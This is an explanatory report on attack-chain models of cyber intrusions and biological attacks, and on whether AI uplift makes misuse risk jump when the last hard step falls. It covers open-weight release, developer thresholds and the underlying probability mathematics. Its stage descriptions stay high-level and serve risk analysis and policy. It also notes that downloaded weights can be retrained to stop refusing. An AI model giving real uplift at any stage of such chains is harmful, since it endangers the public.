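# Attack chains and the last bottleneck: does AI misuse risk jump when the final barrier falls?

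## Harmful projects described as chains of steps

An attack chain describes a harmful project, such as breaking into a computer network or attacking people with a pathogen, as a sequence of steps. The project is conjunctive, meaning that it fails if any step fails. Defenders in computer security and biosecurity have drawn such chains for years, mostly to decide where to put their effort. More recently, people who study AI risks have used them to ask how much danger an AI model adds when it helps with some steps but not others.

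One answer is the last-bottleneck argument, that AI can make step after step easier with little visible effect because one hard step still stops nearly everyone, but the risk jumps when a model removes that step too. The argument matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, alter and run, because developers cannot recall a model once they have published it.

### The kill chain and ATT&CK

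The best-known chain comes from Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin borrowed the term "kill chain" for *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011) from American military targeting doctrine, where it covers six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They explain that the process is called a "chain" because a deficiency at any step interrupts all of it. Military analysts had already described a similar chain for roadside bombs, from the bombers' funding to the explosion.

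The version for computer intrusions has seven stages. The intruder researches targets (reconnaissance), packs malicious code into a file (weaponization), sends it (delivery), and triggers it through a software flaw or a user's mistake (exploitation). The intruder then sets up lasting access to the system (installation), opens a channel for controlling the system remotely (command and control), and finally steals or damages data (actions on objectives).

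Hutchins and colleagues meant this as good news for defenders. If the intruder needs all seven stages, one block anywhere defeats the attempt, and they conclude that intruders have no inherent advantage. Their example is a campaign of three attempts. In December the defenders block the delivery, examine what they caught, and find an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. In March the intruders repackage the same exploit and send it by a new path. They get past the December defences, but a block at another stage stops them. By June the defenders have used what they learned from the failed attempts to layer detections and blocks from weaponization through to command and control.

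MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a more detailed companion to the kill chain called ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers have done in real intrusions. It adds the known ways of carrying out each step that the kill chain lists. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes ATT&CK's two levels. Tactics are the intruder's goals, such as gaining initial access or getting data out, and techniques are the methods for reaching them, such as an email with a malicious attachment.

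### The biorisk chain

The biosecurity equivalent is the biorisk chain. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models the path from an actor's intent to a biological event as a sequence of N steps, with N left open. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) uses five steps: ideation (forming the plan), acquisition of the agent and other components, production in quantity, weaponization (making the product fit for use as a weapon), and delivery against a target. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, uses a coarser division, with a diagram of pathways that marks the point where planning gives way to physical work.

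These stages are a convenient simplification. Walsh warns that a standard chain may oversimplify parts of a plot, and that some plots will not include every step. He also assumes that the chain has the same steps with AI as without it, because he judged that AI tools could not yet reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary. That judgement was about the tools of mid-2024. If AI lets an attacker skip a step, the right chain to analyse is a shorter one.

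### All of the steps, or any of the routes

A chain alone leaves out the attacker's choices. Schneier (1999) supplied the standard way to draw them in *Attack Trees*, although *Foundations of Attack Trees* points to an older tradition in fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to work out how equipment can fail. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. Branches meet either at an AND gate, where the attacker needs every branch, or at an OR gate, where any one is enough.

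Schneier's example is opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange in advance for it to be installed improperly. These are alternatives, so they meet at an OR gate. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which works only if the thief is listening and the owner says the combination aloud, so those two conditions meet at an AND gate.

Once the tree exists, an analyst can assign values to the lowest branches and use them to calculate the values above. If the values are costs, an AND gate takes the sum of its branches and an OR gate takes the cheapest. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of getting into the safe rises only to $60,000, because at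 that price the thief switches to another method (threats, Schneier presumes). He makes a similar point about PGP, a program for encrypting email. People worried about the length of its encryption keys, but making the hardest branch of an OR gate even harder achieves nothing when an attacker can far more easily record the victim's keystrokes.

An attack chain is one path through such a tree, a sequence of steps joined by AND. There are still OR gates within each stage, where ATT&CK lists many techniques for one tactic, and between whole chains, where a different sequence of steps, which this report calls an alternative route, leads to the same harm. A probability calculated for a single chain is the probability of harm by that route only.

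The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model is the most familiar picture of the defender's side. Imperfect barriers are lined up like slices of cheese, and harm gets through only when their holes align. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) adds that in Reason's model the holes open and close at random. The model explains why even a mediocre barrier can be worth adding, since one that stops half of whatever reaches it halves the chance of harm. Similarly, CSET recommends layering safeguards across several steps of the biological pathway.

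But Reason built his model for accidents, and Perneger notes that it emphasises randomness rather than deliberate action. Unlike a hospital error, an attacker can look for the next hole, and may wait for one to open or come back through a different slice. People also interpret the model differently. Perneger surveyed 85 health-care quality and safety professionals who said they knew it well. The image implies that both plugging a hole and adding a slice make the system safer, but 89% agreed about plugging a hole and only 32% about adding a slice.

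### The product rule

The arithmetic of an AND gate with probabilities is multiplication. For a chain of $n$ steps,

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

where $P$ is the chance that the whole chain succeeds and each $p$ is a step probability. Take seven steps, as in the kill chain, and give the attacker an even chance at each. The result is $0.5^7 \approx 0.0078$, or 0.8%. An attacker who is as likely as not to get past any given obstacle completes the project about once in 128 attempts.

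The rule is exact only if each $p$ is the chance that the step succeeds *given that all earlier steps have succeeded*, a condition people easily forget. If fifty of a hundred groups can pass all seven steps and the other fifty can pass none, testing all hundred on each step separately gives a 50% pass rate for every step. Multiplying those rates gives 0.8%, yet fifty of the hundred groups would complete the chain. The correct factors are 50% for the first step and 100% for the other six, because any group that passes the first step can pass the rest.

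Under the same condition, it doesn't matter how finely the chain is divided. Splitting one step into two doesn't change the project's overall probability, provided that the two new probabilities multiply to the old one. But if an analyst writes "50%" beside each step out of habit, a longer list will make the same project look less likely.

Multiplying the chances of success at each step also widens the gap between weak and strong attackers. In an invented example, an amateur with a 10% chance at each of six steps completes the chain once in a million attempts, while a state laboratory with a 90% chance at each step completes it more than half the time. Amateurs would have to outnumber state laboratories by about 530,000 to one to be an equally likely source of an attack. With two steps, the ratio falls to 81 to one. Sandberg and Nelson built their model in *Who Should We Fear More* around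 this effect. They assume that the chance of passing a step rises along an S-shaped curve as an actor grows more powerful, and that weak actors are far more common than powerful ones. The model implies that if an attack happened, the culprit would probably be a powerful actor, but that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of necessary steps falls. Where the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits what actors can achieve the most.

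### Bottlenecks and uplift

The bottleneck is the hardest step, the one whose low chance of success or high cost most reduces the chance that the whole chain succeeds. The last bottleneck is the only hard step left once the others have become easy. It can come anywhere in the sequence, because "last" refers to the order in which the bottlenecks are removed. For example, a chain of seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has an overall chance of about 0.8%. A chain with six steps at 95% and one at 1% has a similar overall chance, about 0.7%, but only this second chain has a bottleneck.

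Finding bottlenecks in real attacks is harder than defining them. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for stages that required a lot of time, effort or knowledge, or that attackers could not easily repeat at scale. They drew on records of real breaches held by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage was relative to the others. They concede that quantifying this is subjective and depends on context. For biology, Walsh rates an unskilled actor's chance of success as high for ideation, medium for delivery, and low for acquisition, production and weaponization. He presents these rough ratings as his own judgement, not as authoritative. On his ratings, the chain has three hard steps, so a tool that removed one would still leave two.

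AI's contribution to a step is called uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with AI than with other tools, such as the internet. A chatbot that explains something a search engine would have found in a minute therefore provides almost no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which brings more sophisticated attacks within the reach of more people, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and at greater scale. In terms of the product rule, capability uplift raises the step probabilities, while throughput uplift mainly raises the number of attempts.

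Walsh shows how small amounts of uplift can combine. He took data from an OpenAI exercise in which 100 participants answered five planning tasks, roughly one for each stage of his chain. Half had a chatbot and the internet, and half had the internet alone. Experts scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 10. Walsh treated the scores as stand-ins for step probabilities, drew from them 10,000 times and multiplied the steps together. The average chance for the whole chain was 0.5% with the internet alone and 1.7% with the chatbot added, more than three times as high. A modest rise at each step, from 0.35 to 0.44, is enough to produce that gap, since $0.35^5$ is about 0.005 and $0.44^5$ is about 0.017.

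The tripling illustrates the arithmetic well but deserves little weight as a measurement. Walsh reports that OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, and multiplying five noisy numbers compounds their noise. He also notes that writing an accurate plan is different from carrying it out.

### Why the shape of the curve matters for open weights

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor what people ask of it, tighten its refusals, close accounts and switch the model off. Publishing the weights gives up all of those controls. Anyone with a copy can run the model unobserved and retrain it until it stops refusing, and deleting the original file does not remove the copies. The developer therefore has to decide whether to publish on the evidence available at the time, and cannot reverse publication later.

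How dangerous this is depends on how risk grows as models improve. If it grows gradually, somewhat better models bring somewhat more harm, perhaps a few more successful intrusions or a plot that gets further than earlier ones did. The developer can publish a model, watch what happens, and hold back the next one if warning signs appear, so it is left with only a small increase in risk that it cannot undo.

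In the chain with six steps at 95% and one at 1%, the hard step limits the whole project. Help with the six easy steps cannot raise the total chance of success above 1%, but help that lifts the hard step to 95% raises the total to about 70%. Before that change, the record of attacks would look much the same as if the technology were harmless, and by the time an attack revealed the difference, the weights would already be on other people's machines. A developer who expects such a jump therefore cannot wait for warning, as one who expects a gradual rise could, and has to test the hard step directly before release or not release the model. Researchers disagree about whether the risk from real attack chains rises gradually or jumps.

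A published model can also become more dangerous because of changes elsewhere. A model that helps with six of seven steps may be safe to publish while almost no one can do the seventh. If a later model or cheaper equipment then removes that barrier, the old model becomes far more useful to an attacker than it was when the developer decided to publish it. A company hosting the same model could respond by restricting it, but published copies stay in circulation.

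A developer who assumes that any release might remove the last barrier will never publish anything, which deprives the researchers, companies and defenders who would have used the weights. Walsh asks risk managers to weigh any increase in risk against the benefits of the technology that causes it, and adds that the benefits are about as hard to quantify as the risk.

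## The argument for a sudden jump, and who disputes it

Written out in full, the last-bottleneck argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A harmful project succeeds only if every one of its steps succeeds.
2. AI has made every step but one easy, or soon will.
3. The remaining step is hard enough to keep the chance of success near zero.
4. A new model makes that step easy too.
5. The chance of success therefore jumps from near zero to something high.

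The conclusion follows from the four premises by the product rule, but those premises are claims about the world, and any of them could be false.

Risk modellers tend to assume premise 1, that every step is necessary, rather than test it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, treats each ATT&CK tactic in an intrusion as necessary and multiplies the probabilities. Premises 2 and 3, about how many hard steps remain, make sense only relative to a specified kind of attacker. A laboratory step that stops nearly every amateur may be routine for a trained virologist, so the same chain can have several bottlenecks for one person and none for another.

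The suddenness comes from premise 4. If the other steps stay the same, the chance of completing the whole chain is proportional to the chance of completing the hard step, so it can only jump if the hard step does. Take the earlier chain, where the other six steps are at 95%, and suppose that the chance at the hard step is 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 95% with five successive models. The chance for the whole chain rises from 0.7% to 4%, 15%, 44% and then 70%. That is steep, but a developer who measured the hard step at every release would notice the rise early. If the chance at the hard step instead goes from 1% to 95% in a single release, measuring the earlier models gives no warning.

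### What exactly is sudden

People who expect a sudden rise in risk could mean the chance that one attempt succeeds, the expected harm per year, or the difference in risk between one model release and the next. These don't have to rise together.

The link between the chance of success and yearly harm is a formula that Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply to each route of attack:

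$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the expected harm from a success. Suppose that $P$ jumps from 0.7% to 70%, but someone makes an attempt only once every twenty years. Successes would go from one in roughly 2,900 years to one in 29, so expected yearly harm would rise about a hundredfold. Someone watching for attacks could still easily see none in the decade after the jump. In practice $N$ would probably change too. An easier project may attract more attempts, which would make yearly harm rise faster than $P$, while defenders who respond to the new danger would reduce that harm.

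The difference between successive releases depends partly on how often developers publish, because frequent releases split a steep rise into steps that each look modest. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives virology test results for several models from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts, while its later models o1 and o3 reached the 89th and 95th percentiles. The gain from o1 to o3 was therefore six points, but the gain from GPT-4o to o3 was 42. These test scores do not directly measure $P$. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids part of this problem because it compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021 rather than with the previous model.

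### Ability and motive

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects the risk of misuse to rise sharply. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Someone able to make a biological weapon has probably spent years in disciplined training and has a career to lose. An AI that could talk an average person through the whole process would "break the correlation between ability and motive", because it would give a virologist's skill to a disturbed loner who wants to kill.

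Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. If one person in a million wants to cause mass death, chance alone would put 0.1 such people among 100,000 trained specialists, and Amodei's point about temperament makes the true figure lower. If AI let 100 million people do the same work, the expected number would be 100. The rise comes mostly from more people being able to make a serious attempt, so risk can jump even if a trained specialist's chance of success stays the same.

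Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's tests showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, which led the company to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. A very small chance is still very small after tripling, and his case for a sharp rise rests instead on a forecast that models are approaching the point where, without safeguards, someone with a science degree in a subject other than biology could complete the entire process of producing a biological weapon.

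He says he would bet against attacks following at once. He thinks the capability could arrive quickly while the harm accumulates over a few years, with millions of people now able to carry out an attack.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that people who could carry out such an attack may not want to. Biological weapons might infect the attacker and are hard to aim, and a project lasting months takes patience that most disturbed individuals lack. He calls this lack of motive "very flimsy protection", since motives change and a rare one "only has to materialize once". Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* offers some support for the objection, noting that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of CSET concludes that having the skill doesn't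 necessarily mean wanting to use it. This is good evidence about people with doctorates but much weaker evidence about Amodei's loner, whom years of graduate training would probably have filtered out.

### The bottleneck wording in developers' thresholds

Company policy also uses the idea of a bottleneck. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws.

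This is broader than the last-bottleneck argument. Because it includes "scaling", a model that let a competent group attack a thousand companies instead of ten could qualify even if the chance of breaking into each one stayed the same. A model can also qualify by finding and exploiting flaws, even if an intruder couldn't manage the rest of the attack chain. OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", covers models that can attack hardened targets with little or no human direction. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes High as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and Critical as introducing new ones.

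Other developers' cyber policies differed. Anterola and colleagues compared the policies and found that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", which includes the number of attacks and the damage from each. The same model could therefore be High under OpenAI's policy but below Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic dropped the cyber category from its policy in February 2026, so it had no cyber threshold when it announced its model Claude Mythos Preview that April. Anterola and colleagues judged that the model met OpenAI's definition of High, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's own policy.

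None of this is evidence that risk jumps. A company would need a threshold to decide which models require extra safeguards even if the danger rose smoothly. OpenAI's models have moved through a sequence of levels. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High before it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical for its next model, Astra. *Path to Astra*, published in September, confirmed Astra as the company's first model at that level. The bottleneck wording may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

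### Many hard steps, and no decisive one

Abi Olvera, of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, rejects the premise that only one hard step remains. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* (2026), she lists six stages that are often difficult, from sourcing to deployment, and says that AI helps substantially with only one of them. The others depend on equipment and practical skill. "AI provides knowledge. It doesn't provide muscle memory", she writes. A legitimate laboratory can call a technician when a machine breaks and ask colleagues when an experiment fails, but a secret one risks exposure by doing either. She too uses the example of seven steps, each with even odds of success, and concludes that if AI helps with some of them, the overall odds "will remain extremely low".

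The strength of that conclusion depends on how many steps "some" means. In her example, making one step certain raises the total from 0.8% to 1.6%, and making three certain raises it to about 6%. The argument is strong as long as AI helps mainly with planning, but it weakens with each physical stage that AI also helps with.

Anterola and colleagues agree with the reasoning. They write that even very large help with the informational stages may hardly raise the chance of success while the physical stages stay very difficult. But they add that AI-assisted laboratory automation applies to some physical stages, and that most tests measure planning and written knowledge. There is therefore the least evidence about what AI can do at the stages that matter most to Olvera's case.

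Others deny that any single step is decisive. Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, interviewed biology and biosecurity experts for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He reports that many emphasised that "there isn't a single technical 'hard step'" that blocks every attempt today, or whose removal would make success certain. Many preferred the Swiss cheese model. Righetti infers that removing one layer raises the risk, though by less when the other layers are strong, and that removing several can multiply it. In his model of lone attackers and very small groups, AI that eroded both the laboratory and planning barriers would make an epidemic about seven times as likely in a given year, from a low base.

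These are impressions experts gave in interviews about one kind of attack, and he doesn't say how many experts disagreed. A similar argument has come up in a regulatory dispute over ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) uses Sandberg and Nelson's model to argue that making several steps easier raises the chance of success because it effectively shortens the chain. This was a reply to researchers who held that a biological tool adds meaningfully to real-world risk only if it changes the outcome by itself. The paper judges that ESM3 could make four of seven steps easier, and acknowledges that this judgement is subjective.

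Olvera and Righetti's experts disagree less than they seem to. Both describe a chain with several barriers, but Olvera considers one unskilled person's odds of success, while Righetti considers everyone who might try in a year. If AI raised the odds from one in 100,000 to seven in 100,000, nearly every attempt would still fail, as Olvera expects, and the expected number of successes would be seven times as high. Her argument is a good reason to doubt a jump to high odds, but it does not show that the smaller rise is harmless.

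### "Safe to release now, dangerous later"

If the last-bottleneck argument is right, an open-weight model can become far more dangerous after release without changing. Suppose it raises the chance of success at each of six steps from 50% to 95%, while the seventh stays at 1%. The overall chance of success goes from 0.016% to 0.7%, which a developer might reasonably accept. If the seventh step then rises to 95% for some other reason, the overall chance becomes 70% with the model, compared with 1.5% without it. The model multiplies the chance by 47 in both cases, and it looked safe at release only because the chance without it was tiny.

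*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes open release as the form of deployment most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse. A threshold based on "existing bottlenecks" doesn't solve this problem, because a developer applies it before release, when the seventh step may still block everyone.

The old model matters only if whatever removes the last barrier doesn't also supply the other six steps. If a later open-weight model can help with the whole chain, an attacker will use that one, and the earlier release adds almost nothing. The old model becomes dangerous when the last barrier falls to cheaper equipment, a specialised tool, or a hosted model that would refuse to help with the other steps. Such combinations are plausible in biology. Anterola and colleagues distinguish language models, which mostly lower informational barriers, from biological design tools, which help design biological agents.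 Transformer reports that most design tools are open-source, and that Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects AI agents to operate them for users within a few years.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei argues that cyber risks have already arrived and that biological ones may soon follow. If he is right about biology, developers may soon be unable to release capable open models safely. He wants governments to be able to block or reverse the release of dangerous models, but only blocking would work for open weights.

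If Olvera is right, the safe period is longer, because several barriers would have to fall before the odds became high. That leaves time to notice and to stop publishing stronger models, although copies already in circulation would keep contributing to the chain. On the view of Righetti's experts, there may be little or no safe period, because a model that weakens one layer already adds some risk. The developer has to decide now whether the benefits are worth that risk, rather than wait for the fall of a last barrier that may not exist.

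### The facts in dispute

The positions part on a handful of factual questions:

- How many hard steps does a given kind of attacker still face? Olvera counts several for an unskilled person, and the last-bottleneck argument needs exactly one.
- Can AI help with physical work as well as planning? Amodei thinks that patient, interactive guidance over weeks or months could carry an average person through it, and Olvera thinks that much of the skill comes only with practice.
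- When a hard step does become easy, does that happen within one model release or over several?
- How many people would try if they could? Both the size of any rise in yearly harm and the delay before anyone sees it depend on this.
- Can attackers go around a step that stays hard, and can defenders strengthen another one before attackers take advantage?

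## What multiplying step probabilities implies

### Five steps, made easy one at a time

Suppose an attack chain has five steps, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance of completing it is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. Now suppose new tools make the steps certain to succeed, one after another.

| Steps made certain | Chance of completing the chain | Ratio to the row above | Percentage points added |
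|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | | |
| 1 | 0.01% | 10 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 1% | 10 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 100% | 10 | 90 |

Each removal multiplies the chance of success by ten. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the points form a straight line. On an ordinary chart, the first three removals barely raise the line, and the fifth accounts for 90% of the total rise. The same numbers can therefore be described as a steady rise in risk or as a sudden jump.

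If the number of attempts and the harm per success stay the same, the fifth removal adds ten times as much expected yearly harm as the fourth. The ratios are more useful for anticipating the danger, but only if someone can tell a chance of one in 100,000 from one in 10,000.

How easily defenders can see the risk rising depends on the number of attempts. If criminals try a million intrusions a year, removing the first barrier raises yearly successes from ten to 100, and removing the second raises them to 1,000, so defenders can watch the trend. If there are only ten attempts a year, the average wait for a success shrinks from 10,000 years to 1,000, then 100, then ten, then one. Defenders would probably see no successes until the third or fourth barrier was removed, so the same tenfold increases that look gradual for a common crime can look sudden for a rare one.

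The five steps are identical, so removing the fifth raised the chance the most only because it came last. If the model that removed it had come out first, it would have moved the chance from 0.001% to 0.01%. The earlier removals were just as necessary, since without any one of them the final chance would be 10% instead of 100%. This makes it hard to say how much risk a particular release added. The second model added 0.09 percentage points on the day of its release, and the fifth added 90. But if we average over every possible order of release, each model accounts for a fifth of the total increase.

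The big final gain also needs a condition. If a step probability rises from $p$ to $p'$, and the other steps multiply to $R$, then

$$\text{gain} = (p' - p) \times R$$

For the fifth removal, $R$ is 1. Suppose instead that the other steps still multiply to 0.001. Removing a bottleneck of 0.1 then moves the chance of success only from 0.0001 to 0.001. The ratio is still ten, but the gain is less than a tenth of a percentage point. $R$ is also the ceiling for the whole chain. So the news that a model has removed "a bottleneck" says little about absolute risk until someone estimates $R$ for the attackers in question. (The formula also assumes that $R$ stays the same when $p$ changes, which it may not if the steps depend on one another.)

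### Thirty-two steps that improve together

A more capable model may get somewhat better at every step at once, and the chance of completing the whole chain can then climb steeply even if no single step was a bottleneck.

Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that relies on a simulated attack with 32 steps, so 32 is a realistic length for an example. In this example, every step has the same reliability and a run ends at its first failure.

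| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98.4% | 60% | 24.8 |

Raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 98.4% makes completion of a 32-step chain about 17 times as likely. At 90% reliability, 32 steps contain 3.2 failures on average, and an attacker needs zero. At 95% the average is 1.6, and at 98.4% it is about 0.5. When failures are rare, the chance of having none is roughly $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the average number of failures, and each cut in the per-step failure rate lowers $m$ by 32 times as much.

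The same improvement looks steadier in the right-hand column. The average run gets nearly three times as far in the last row as in the second.

### How sharp the rise is

The table does not show whether the rise would be sudden, because it leaves out how hard it is to get from 90% to 98.4%.

A common way to model this is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which the chance of success starts near zero, rises fastest in the middle and levels off near one. (Sandberg and Nelson used an S-shaped curve too, for the power of an attacker.) Let $c$ stand for capability, measured so that each added unit multiplies the odds of passing a step by $e$, about 2.7. Then

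$$p(c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c}}$$

On this curve, raising reliability from 90% to 98.4% takes 1.9 units, almost as much as the 2.2 units from 50% to 90%. The last few percentage points of reliability are hard to gain, which offsets much of their effect in a long chain.

For $n$ identical steps, the chance of completing the chain is

$$P_n(c) = \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-c}}\right)^n = \left(1+e^{-c}\right)^{-n}$$

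Now measure capability from a new starting point by writing $c = x + \ln n$. Since $e^{-(x+\ln n)} = e^{-x}/n$,

$$P_n = \left(1+\frac{e^{-x}}{n}\right)^{-n} \longrightarrow \exp\left(-e^{-x}\right) \text{ as } n \text{ grows}$$

The derivation ends with the standard limit $(1+a/n)^n \to e^a$. The result is the Gumbel curve, which describes the largest of many random values. It fits attack chains because an attacker must be good enough to overcome the hardest obstacle in a chain to complete it.

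The limit has the same shape for every long chain. Adding steps shifts the curve right by $\ln n$, which delays the rise, but after the first few steps it hardly changes its steepness.

| Number of steps | Capability at 10% | Capability at 50% | Capability at 90% | Width from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
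| 1,000 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 3.1 |

If capability grew by one unit a year, the chance of completing a single step would take 4.4 years to rise from 10% to 90%, and the chance of completing a thousand-step chain would take 3.1 years. Adding steps makes the rise faster but not sudden, and mostly delays it.

The bottom of the curve is an important exception, because multiplication does make the rise more abrupt there. A single step takes 4.7 units to go from a 0.1% to a 10% chance of success, while a chain of 32 steps takes only 1.2. A developer may hope to notice the danger of a rare and catastrophic attack in this range, but a long chain goes from the first faint signs to a serious chance of success about four times as fast.

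The derivation assumes that all steps are equally hard. Suppose instead that one of five steps needs five more units of capability than the others. By the time an attacker has a fair chance at that step, they are nearly certain to succeed at the other four, so the chain follows the hard step's curve and its 10% to 90% width goes back up to about 4.2. In this last-bottleneck case, multiplying the probabilities makes the chain's curve barely sharper than the hard step's.

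Sharpness therefore depends mainly on how step reliability grows with capability, and on how fast capability grows. Doubling the steepness of the step curve halves every width in the table, but adding steps can't do this, however many are added. People who expect a sudden jump need evidence about the individual steps, such as evidence that models acquire a required skill all at once.

### The O-ring theory

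Economists have worked with the same arithmetic since Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, applied it to production. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the cold made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. In Kremer's model a product takes $n$ tasks, and a worker's skill $q$ is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, after the worker has done a task. Leaving aside the capital employed, expected output is

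$$E(y) = n\,B \prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

where $B$ is output per worker when nobody makes mistakes. A firm cannot make up for one bad worker with two mediocre ones. Because the skills multiply, small differences between workers become large differences in output, which Kremer offers as part of the reason why American income per head was twenty times that of Bangladesh.

His central result is close to the last-bottleneck argument. Firms with highly skilled workers in the first $n-1$ tasks value skill in the remaining task most, so they bid the most for it. Similarly, help with one step of an attack is most useful to people who can already do the others. If an attack has five steps and an AI raises the chance of success at one of them from 10% to 100%, the overall chance of success rises by 0.009 percentage points for an attacker with a 10% chance at each of the other four, and by 59 points for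 one with a 90% chance. A developer who tests a model only on novices could therefore miss the people it helps most.

The parallel has limits. Kremer assumes that workers' mistakes are independent, and he allows a flawed product to keep part of its value. He also predicts that more skilled workers will use more complex technologies with more tasks, so the length of the chain is partly a choice, and a weak attacker can choose a simpler plan.

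Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers catch a mistake before wasting more effort on the item. The best workers then go to the later stages, because a mistake there destroys more finished work. Rembrandt, for example, painted the faces after his assistants had prepared the canvas. An attacker has a similar reason to want reliable help late in a chain, where a failure wastes the most preparation. Multiplying the step probabilities doesn't capture this, because the product is the same whichever step is unreliable.

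### Weak links in automation

The Stanford economist Charles Jones extends the idea to economic growth in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), arguing that "weak links" will slow the gains from AI. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. In one of his illustrative calculations, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19%.

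*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which every task is essential and total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task. In a simulation where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth eventually explodes, with incomes becoming infinite around 2060, but "only when the last weak links are automated away". This looks like the last-bottleneck argument applied to a whole economy, except that growth speeds up for decades beforehand. The figures come from a preliminary draft.

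Jones and Tonetti's account of the past supports the claim that improving the easy steps achieves little. They estimate that American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023 if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, even though the machines kept improving. The estimate depends on judgments by ChatGPT's Deep Research tool about which tasks firms automated in which year, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement".

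Under a strict weakest-link rule, a chain is only as likely to succeed as its least likely step. The chain of five 10% steps would have a 10% chance of success instead of 0.001%, and improving one step, or even four, would not change that. Under the product rule, improving any step raises the total in proportion. Evidence that weak links hold back an economy therefore doesn't show that an attacker gains nothing from help with a few steps.

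*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) uses a multiplicative model and includes an effect that the five-step table leaves out. In the model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better. An attacker who no longer has to write malicious code or search the literature can put the time saved into the hard step. If that raises the chance of completing the hard step from 1% to 3%, AI help with the easy steps has tripled the overall chance of success without directly helping with the hard one. The size of this effect depends on whether time is the attacker's main constraint. Extra weeks help someone who needs practice more than someone who has no equipment.

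Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms adopt automation in lumps even when its quality improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating others. Recorded misuse could similarly move in lumps, because attackers may ignore a tool until it handles enough of the chain to be worth reorganising around. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that the order of tasks matters as well as the share AI can do. A count such as "AI helps with four of the seven steps" doesn't show whether those steps are consecutive.

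The production models measure how hard it is to complete a chain of steps. They are less useful for estimating how much harm follows from breaking one, which matters because the target of an attack is also a chain. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks", because damaging one link can do great harm. An attacker needs every step of the plan to work, but may need to break only one part of a financial system to stop the rest.

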